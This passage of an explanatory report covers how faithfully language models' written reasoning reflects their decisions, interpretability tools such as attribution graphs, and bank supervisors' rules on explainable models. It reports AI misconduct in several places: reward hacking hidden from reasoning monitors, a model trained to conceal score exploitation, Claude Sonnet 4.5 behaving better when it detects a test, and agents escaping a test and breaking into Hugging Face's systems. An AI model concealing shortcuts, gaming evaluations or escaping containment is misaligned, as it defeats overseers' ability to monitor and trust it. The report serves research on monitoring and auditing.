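Some researchers have looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One method is to ask a model whether X is greater than Y and then whether Y is greater than X. If it answers yes both times, with an argument for each, at least one of the arguments is wrong, and perhaps neither is the real reason for the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt and observing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. In one example, a model's reasoning wrongly attributed its choice of a television show to the show's fame. In other cases, the reasoning made no false claim but left out an important part of the decision.

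*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers containing a plainly illogical step that the model did not acknowledge. To test whether models could recognise such steps, the researchers had them grade their own answers in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed an error. The researchers took such results as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so the fact that it flagged all 13 is weaker evidence than it looks.

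### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much measured faithfulness depends on the way the judgement in step 4 is made. He scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first was a search for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then passed any case it had missed to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the resulting faithfulness rates for some of the models.

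| Model | Phrase search | Search, then panel | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the second method and seventh under the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Much of the disagreement concerns the hint about the professor. In 883 of those cases the second method detected an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the opposite happened only twice. A model might write that the professor favours C and that it will work the problem out independently, then argue for C. Its text mentions the hint, but a reader would conclude that the hint did not affect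 the answer.

Claude's stricter standard seems closer to what Alice needs, since she wants to know what decided her case, not just what the model noticed. But nobody labelled a sample of the cases by hand, so we can't tell which method makes the fewest mistakes. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each text, so it could have missed an acknowledgement that came later. Half of one model's texts ran to more than 3,800 tokens, which is probably several times as long as that limit.

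The testing itself is cheap. Claude's judgements cost $48.99 in total, or about half a cent per case.

### Google's training accident

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards successful attempts at a task. Models sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google normally avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed in October that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning in one training run. The model could then avoid the penalty by not writing about a shortcut, even if it still took it.

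According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased as much as those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

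The fall of 61% overstates how much the model concealed. The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned at all fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a drop of less than a third. The 61% figure is based on word counts, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

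A rule that rewards explanations for looking good could lead models to leave out factors that still affect their decisions. Suppose a supervisor penalises banks whenever a model's reasoning mentions an applicant's postcode. A bank could respond by removing postcodes from the model's inputs, or by training the model until its reasoning stops mentioning them. The explanations would omit postcodes in both cases, but in the second the postcode could still affect who gets a loan. The supervisor would do better to change the postcode on a sample of applications and see whether the decisions change, because it is harder to pass that test by changing only the wording of the explanations.

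Developers could also leave the reasoning out of the reward, as Google tries to do. However, grading each step of a model's reasoning might make the model more reliable, and the Frontier Model Forum says this kind of training could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Training can also still influence reasoning that isn't graded. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding results alone can favour reasoning that rationalises whatever earns the reward.

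### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They found that monitoring the reasoning can catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. As with attributions, a mention of Alice's postcode would give an investigator a strong lead, but its absence would prove little.

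A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. In the ordinary hint test, the hint states the answer, so the model has nothing to work out. Researchers can instead write a hint that requires a calculation. For example, a hint might say that the number of the correct option is the remainder when 7 × 13 is divided by 4. Since 91 = 4 × 22 + 3, the hint points to the third option, C. A capable model could do this calculation without writing it out, but with large enough numbers it would have to show the working, and a reader would then see that it was using the hint.

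*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models with hints that took computation to decode, including long multiplications and logic puzzles. Every model followed each type of hint without mentioning it at a rate of 30% or lower, even when it could have decoded the hint without writing out its reasoning. However, nobody had told the models to hide anything, and a rate near 30% would still be far too high for a bank that had to give every principal reason for a refusal.

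A language model's written reasoning is least helpful for the decisions that people most often want explained. A model needs little working to read a short loan application and recommend a refusal, so it need not write down its real reason. Written reasoning is more helpful for long tasks, such as investigating suspected fraud across hundreds of transactions.

Models can also do more and more work without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many models answered more accurately when given meaningless filler text. On one test, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7% to 91.7%, though the way the researchers had to test it may have affected which responses they counted. The filler contained no reasoning, so the models must have done useful work that readers couldn't see.

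*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. They tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take the student about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra's design may be part of the reason. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that the model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

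Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models' written reasoning may be a fragile source of evidence. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

### No agreed measure or pass mark

Researchers continue to propose new measures of faithfulness. For some, they cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on the written reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes measuring faithfulness together with efficiency. As with the measures for attributions, a model could do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another.

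Even the hint test does not yet give repeatable scores. Young's second and third methods agreed on 73.1% of cases, well below the agreement rate between the Stanford index's two scorers. Young recommends that researchers publish a range of results from several scoring methods instead of a single rate.

Neither these studies nor the international standards on explainability set a pass mark. If a regulator required a faithfulness rate of at least 80%, five of Young's 12 models would pass with the phrase search, seven with the panel and three with Claude as the judge. OLMo-3.1-32B would pass only with Claude, although Claude was the strictest judge overall.

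## Tracing the computation inside a language model

A language model's written reasoning can describe a method that the model never used, so some researchers examine the computation itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One of its main tools is the attribution graph, which maps the internal features that led to a particular output and how they influenced each other. Such a graph is meant to show the steps between Alice's income and the refusal, whereas an attribution to inputs would show only how much her income counted.

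### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a group of neurons then processes the information at each token. A neuron is a unit that combines its inputs into one number, called its activation. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score.

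Anyone with a copy of the model can record all these activations, but a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. If so, a list of the neurons most active when a model read Alice's application would explain very little.

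### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to translate a model's activations into more readable units, called features. It represents the activations at one point in the model with a few features from a very large set, then produces an approximation of the original activations from those features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as Texas or a late payment.

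An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model gets from one state to the next. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which learns to predict a group of neurons' output from its input and can therefore stand in for those neurons. If x is the input and y the neurons' true output, a simple transcoder calculates

a = JumpReLU(W₁x) and ŷ = W₂a

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The values left in a are the active features, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of y. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

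‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

A higher λ leaves fewer features for a person to read, usually at the cost of a worse prediction.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version in which a feature can contribute to the output of several layers. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token.

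Someone then has to name the features, mostly by reading passages of text that activate them. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could check this by testing every sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test every possible loan application, so mistakes about a feature labelled "unreliable borrower" would be harder to find.

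### From a replacement model to a graph

Researchers build a replacement model by replacing the original model's neurons with the transcoder's features. The replacement makes errors, so for each prompt they add a correction at every layer and copy the original's attention patterns. These changes guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

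The graph shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a "capital" feature has an activation of 3, and their weights to a "say Austin" feature are 0.5 and 1. "Texas" contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 and "capital" contributes 3 × 1 = 3, so "say Austin" receives 5. As with Shapley values, the contributions add up exactly to the total, but they describe the replacement model, not the original language model.

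Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds often remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand to make a diagram that people can follow.

To test the graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The hint test is similar, but researchers change the prompt instead of the features.

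### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly added "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

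The graph showed signs of both. On the main path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it. The researchers then changed groups of features in the original model:

| Change | What the model produced instead of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
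| Suppress "say a capital" | Words other than capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The California features came from tracing a separate prompt about Oakland. The Sacramento result is the best evidence for the two-step path, because the graph predicted a specific new answer, which the original model gave. It shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much they contributed to the original "Austin" compared with the shortcut.

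The researchers named and grouped the features before testing them, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. But they typically tried each change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, so the tests probably make the graphs look somewhat better than they are.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using separate sets of features. One set estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with one near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another set dealt only with the last digits and computed that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. This differs from the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens.

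When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. This left the model's estimate of the answer's size intact but changed the last digit to the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the graph represented the separation between the two paths more accurately than the details of either path.

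Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

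The hint test can't easily detect this kind of invented method. But the model explained the sum after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, the answer might have depended on that text.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successful cases, and even those explain only a small part of what the model did.

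*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes medical examples, which are closer to the decisions people want explained. One prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph of the model's computation contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a rival diagnosis. In another case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two diagnoses or responding to the danger of one of them.

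Some gaps come from the method itself. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they do not explain why the model moved information from one place to another. In one example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right answer. A loan decision might raise the same problem, since the model would have to find and compare facts from different parts of a form.

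The graphs also normally show only active features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off.

The corrections also hide other steps in the computation. In one prompt that used scrambled capital letters to ask for malicious software, corrections made up nearly everything at the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

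Several measurements show how far the replacement is from the original:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Same most likely next token, without corrections, in a small research model | 50% of test prompts |
| Average error in rebuilding the neurons' output, small research model | 11.5% |
| The same error for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Correlation between a feature's predicted influence on another feature and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |

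The 50% figure comes from prompts that the research model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement would presumably do better on easier prompts. The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain real information about the original model. But errors build up from layer to layer, and predictions become much worse many layers after a change.

A larger dictionary of features would not solve every problem. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active whenever the model was about to write "during", but found none that was active in all twelve such prompts. Features also tended to become more specific as the dictionary grew. An auditor looking for a single "postcode" feature might therefore miss many narrower ones.

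### What tracing costs

Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. About a quarter of attempts succeed, so if every attempt takes three hours, each satisfying explanation requires about 12 hours of expert work. A bank that refused 1,000 people a month would need 12,000 hours of work a month, or about 80 full-time specialists, to produce 1,000 such explanations, even if every application were only tens of words long.

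Someone also has to train a feature dictionary for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing required for two small open models from Google's Gemma 2 series:

| Model | Features | Time on one H100 chip | Cost at an assumed $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 210 hours | $630 |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3,844 hours | About $11,500 |

These are modest sums for a regulator or a large bank, but they leave out staff, failed attempts and storage. Training usually takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the two dictionaries would have about 63 billion and 380 billion parameters, each some 30 to 40 times the size of the model it describes. At two bytes per parameter, they would occupy about 130 and 770 gigabytes. The researchers also store the original model's activations during training. The leading commercial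 models are probably much larger than either Gemma model, and a dictionary for one would cost correspondingly more.

### Tests against a known answer

Nobody fully knows what happens inside a language model, but researchers can give one a hidden aim and see whether auditors find it. In 2025 Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden aim, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and didn't find the aim. This is a good reason to give auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

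Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents given these descriptions did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

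These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of the company's older tools "don't speak for themselves". But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being true or readable. A fluent description could therefore be wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check their findings with other methods.

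Benchmarks give less encouraging results for sparse autoencoders. One task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, is to find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Autoencoder features were no better for this than the raw numbers in the model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues cite research showing that scores for circuits, the groups of connected features that produce a behaviour, can change greatly with seemingly minor choices about how to switch off part of a model. Measures of attribution have the same weakness.

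In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared autoencoder features with probes on a practical task, recognising harmful requests from a model's activations. Probes are simple formulas that researchers fit to labelled examples to detect one property. The probes did better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority and announced this in a post listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

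The comparison is fair when people already know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, or of decisions influenced by a postcode. Features can also suggest something nobody thought to label, and a test on a known category does not measure that.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. Some want to reverse-engineer a model completely, so that people could in principle check every mechanism. Others want to build partial tools and judge them by how well they do a particular job.

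*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. One example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests but had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal for being tested, it misbehaved in about 8%. They could therefore discover that the original score was misleading without a full account of the model. The 8% figure is less certain, because the suppression was partial and might have affected other behaviour.

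Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically aimed mainly for full understanding, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. He gives two reasons that bear on explanation. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a poorer guide. There have also been several incidents in which AI systems behaved badly, and investigators need to establish why.

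The team is still developing its older methods. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new kind of sparse autoencoder, and the October edition describes an improved "lens" for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes built to detect reward hacking as it happens.

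The ambitious aim still has defenders. In October 2026 Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly, without a dictionary. He says the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, much of the effort spent training dictionaries is unnecessary, and researchers could avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

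His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others supplied more evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. They switched off all but the most active neurons in a language model and measured how much worse its predictions became. For each token, this model uses only selected parts of each layer, which together contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping 320 of these (7.8%) increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

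That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous researcher, extended the test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person reading an explanation cares about the number, so larger models could still be harder to follow even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

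Other critics doubt that the field is close to full understanding. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). There is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage, so it is best read as a strong opinion.

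The case for partial tools is stronger for anyone who has to assess a model now. A second team can measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate of a probe for reward hacking, but nobody has a comparable score for how well people understand a whole model. However, each partial tool finds only what its makers built it to find. A bank's model could pass a dozen probes and still turn down applicants for a reason that none of the probes covers.

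### Whether a regulator could use these methods

A regulator with specialist staff could trace some decisions by an open-weights model today. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open models and a website for exploring the graphs. A graph could suggest how the model reached a decision, but the regulator would have to confirm that explanation by other means.

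An assessor could not use a graph of a model's computation to certify that the model had decided properly. Researchers do not agree on whether to describe a model in features or neurons. When they use features, people group them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their groupings make sense, and they report no test of whether a second team would draw the same diagram. There is also no agreed standard for a pass. A method that works on a quarter of short prompts would leave most decisions unexplained.

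Closed models also limit who can trace a computation. If Alice's bank sends applications to a model on a developer's computers, the bank never sees the activations, so neither it nor its supervisor can trace a decision without the developer's help. Even investigators working in a developer's offices may lack the access they need. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the six days that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent investigating at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability". Henry attributes this partly to immature tools, which struggle with long tasks by large models.

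Many of the questions a regulator is likely to ask don't require tracing. The postcode test described earlier, for example, takes far less than 12 hours per case. Tracing is more useful when such tests may be unreliable, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it identified a situation as a test.

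## Bank supervisors and models that are hard to explain

A bank supervisor can demand a model's documents and test results and question the people who run it, unlike customers and most outside researchers. Supervisors have long examined banks' models because a bad one can cost a bank a lot of money, for example by underestimating how many borrowers will default. Much of their guidance on controlling this danger, which they call model risk management, predates the wide use of complex AI models in banking.

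### What a bank has to show

At the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They found that few other countries had any. Broadly, the guidelines expect a bank to:

- rate each model's risk, according to its complexity, its importance to the bank and its effect on customers;
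- document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations;
- have people who did not build the model validate it, which means checking that its design is sound and suits its purpose;
- monitor whether it still works as conditions change;
- give the board and senior managers enough understanding to challenge it.

Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability explicitly, but the others imply it, because nobody can document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without some understanding of the model.

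Canada and the US have since moved in opposite directions. The Canadian supervisor, OSFI, had issued only a draft when Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote. The final version, *Guideline E-23*, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers explainability at most stages of a model's life. Whoever proposes a model considers how much explainability it needs. Developers work to explainability requirements, which may be stricter for models that act more independently or affect customers more. Independent reviewers check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and the bank passes explanations to the people who need them. OSFI added much of this because firms had asked for more guidance, but it left banks to decide what counts as appropriate.

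In the US, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the 2021 handbook in which the OCC defined explainability and told banks to decide whether a model was explainable enough for its use. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, never uses the word "explainability". It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one possible way to check a model's design.

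The new guidance is also weaker. Examiners long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law, according to Davis Polk's *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026). Now supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

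### A credit model under examination

Suppose Alice's bank replaces its scorecard with a model like FinRegLab's XGBoost model, which has many decision trees and uses 652 facts about each applicant, and an examiner applies the guidelines in the table literally. The guidelines come from several countries, so no real examiner would apply them all.

| What the examiner asks for | What the bank can show | Result on a literal reading |
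|---|---|---|
| A risk rating | A high rating, because the model is complex and affects customers | Pass |
| Documents setting out the model's logic and limitations | The data, the training method and every tree, but no account of the logic that a person could follow | Fail on logic |
| A method that is clear to everyone with a stake in the model (UAE) | A technical paper and a chart of the most important facts | Fail |
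| An independent check of the design | Accurate forecasts for loans left out of the training data, and a comparison with simpler models | Partial pass |
| Managers who can challenge the model | Reports of its error rates | Probable fail |
| Loan staff who can question its assumptions when a result looks wrong (US, 2011) | SHAP values for the decision | Fail, unless someone can connect the values to an assumption |
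| Monitoring of performance and key assumptions (UAE) | Monthly figures for forecast and actual defaults | Pass on performance, fail on any assumption nobody has identified |
| An internal audit of the process | Records showing that staff followed the bank's procedures | Pass |

The model passes checks that involve reading a disclosure or comparing a forecast with the outcome, but has trouble with those that require a person to understand it. Its high risk rating makes this worse, because riskier models face more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most under the rules for the models that lack it.

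Some models also update themselves as new data arrive, so a model could be rather different a few months after an examiner approves it. Banks generally have to follow a set procedure when they change a model, but it isn't clear which automatic updates count as changes.

The result would depend on the country. An American examiner could not criticise the bank just for departing from the new guidance. The bank would still have to give refused borrowers accurate reasons in its notices, and an examiner could act if the reasons were false. Under Canada's guideline, the bank could approve the model despite known weaknesses if other measures compensated for them, or if the people responsible gave a justification for using it anyway. The second option is lenient, since a bank can nearly always find some justification.

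### A language model from an outside supplier

The bank would have problems sooner if it paid a developer for access to a language model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions. The bank cannot document the training data, because the developer keeps most of the details secret. Independent validators may not be able to learn how the model works. They can test its recommendations, but they may get different answers for the same application, and the developer might change the model afterward. The model can produce a fluent explanation of its recommendation, but that explanation may not describe how it reached the result.

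Other uses would be even harder to validate. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but if the model summarises customers' files, there may be no correct summary to compare its output with.

This is a common problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors differ in how they would treat such a model:

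| Country | Rule | Likely result for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands it | Rejected |
| Japan | Validation may have to rely on the best information available | Could pass |
| US, 2011 | A bank may rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs | Could pass |
| US, April 2026 | The guidance excludes generative AI | The bank chooses its own controls |
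| Canada, from May 2027 | Reviewers evaluate explainability, including for third-party models | Could pass with compensating measures or a justification |

Only the UAE's rule sets a clear threshold for passing. Taken literally, it would exclude every large language model, because even their developers don't fully understand them.

The OCC (2026) partly filled the American gap in November with a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI. Examiners consider sixteen areas, including testing, data and suppliers. They may judge a system's risk more by the consequences of its failure and how much it does without human oversight than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments might therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

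Explainability is one of about nine factors a bank might consider in rating a system, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Separately, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) presents new guidance on third-party risks that four agencies proposed in September.

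Banks are also trying newer methods. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The bank in this example would need the developer's help to use such a method.

### The case for accepting limited explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose changing the rules so that banks can use some models that fall short of them. Their argument has four steps:

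1. Existing techniques cannot reliably explain the most complex models, so a strict requirement would amount to a ban.
2. Complex models can perform better, which helps banks manage risk and serve customers.
3. Other safeguards can limit the harm from a model that nobody can fully explain.
4. Supervisors should therefore accept limited explainability in some uses.

The unreliability of explanations doesn't favour either side by itself. A cautious supervisor could accept that explanations are unreliable and conclude that banks should keep to readable models for important decisions. The argument depends on the claims about performance and safeguards.

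The exception would be narrow. Banks would normally have to use readable models for critical activities, or explain complex ones with a suite of techniques, since a single technique may not be informative enough. They would set a standard of explainability for each use. A model that missed the standard could qualify only if it missed by a limited amount and performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank might also have to:

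- test frequently, sometimes through third parties, whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- monitor its outputs, control its data more strictly and have people oversee it;
- install circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- be ready to withdraw it quickly if serious flaws appear.

These safeguards work better for some failures than others. A circuit breaker could stop a model that suddenly began approving everyone, but it probably would not stop one that had always marked down applicants from certain postcodes. That model would also pass a stability test, because it treated those applicants the same way every time. The bank would have to compare decisions across groups or run the postcode test described earlier to find the fault. Human oversight is also less useful when the person cannot tell why the model made its recommendation.

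The condition that a model may fall short of the standard by only a limited amount is also hard to apply. Without an accepted measure of how good an explanation is, a bank and its supervisor could agree that a model falls short but disagree about how far.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise a more cautious option from guidance by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. An insurer could keep a simple model for its decisions and use a complex one only to challenge and refine it. For example, if staff used the complex model to find that two facts together predicted losses, they could examine the combination and add it to the simple model. The insurer would gain some of the complex model's accuracy and still be able to explain each decision.

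### Whether complex models predict better

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the claim about performance, arguing that when data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as incomes and missed payments, a carefully built readable model often predicts about as well as a complex one. She and her colleagues entered a readable model in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. Her argument does not extend to raw images or text, where individual pixels or letters mean little.

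FinRegLab's study of credit card applicants seems to contradict her. Given pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, XGBoost ranked 87% correctly and the logistic regression ranked 82% correctly. XGBoost therefore misranked over a quarter fewer pairs (13% rather than 18%). A large lender would probably value that improvement.

But XGBoost used 652 facts about each person and the logistic regression used 44, so some or all of the gain could have come from the extra facts. Using the same 44 facts, the logistic regression beat the small neural network by two points, which is closer to what Rudin would predict. The researchers also did little manual refinement, whereas her argument is about carefully refined models.

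A better test would give the builders of a readable model all 652 facts and time to select and combine them. A bank would have little reason to use XGBoost if their model reached 86%, but a much better case for it if their model stayed at 82%. However, a readable model that used hundreds of facts would be hard for anyone to follow, even if each part were simple.

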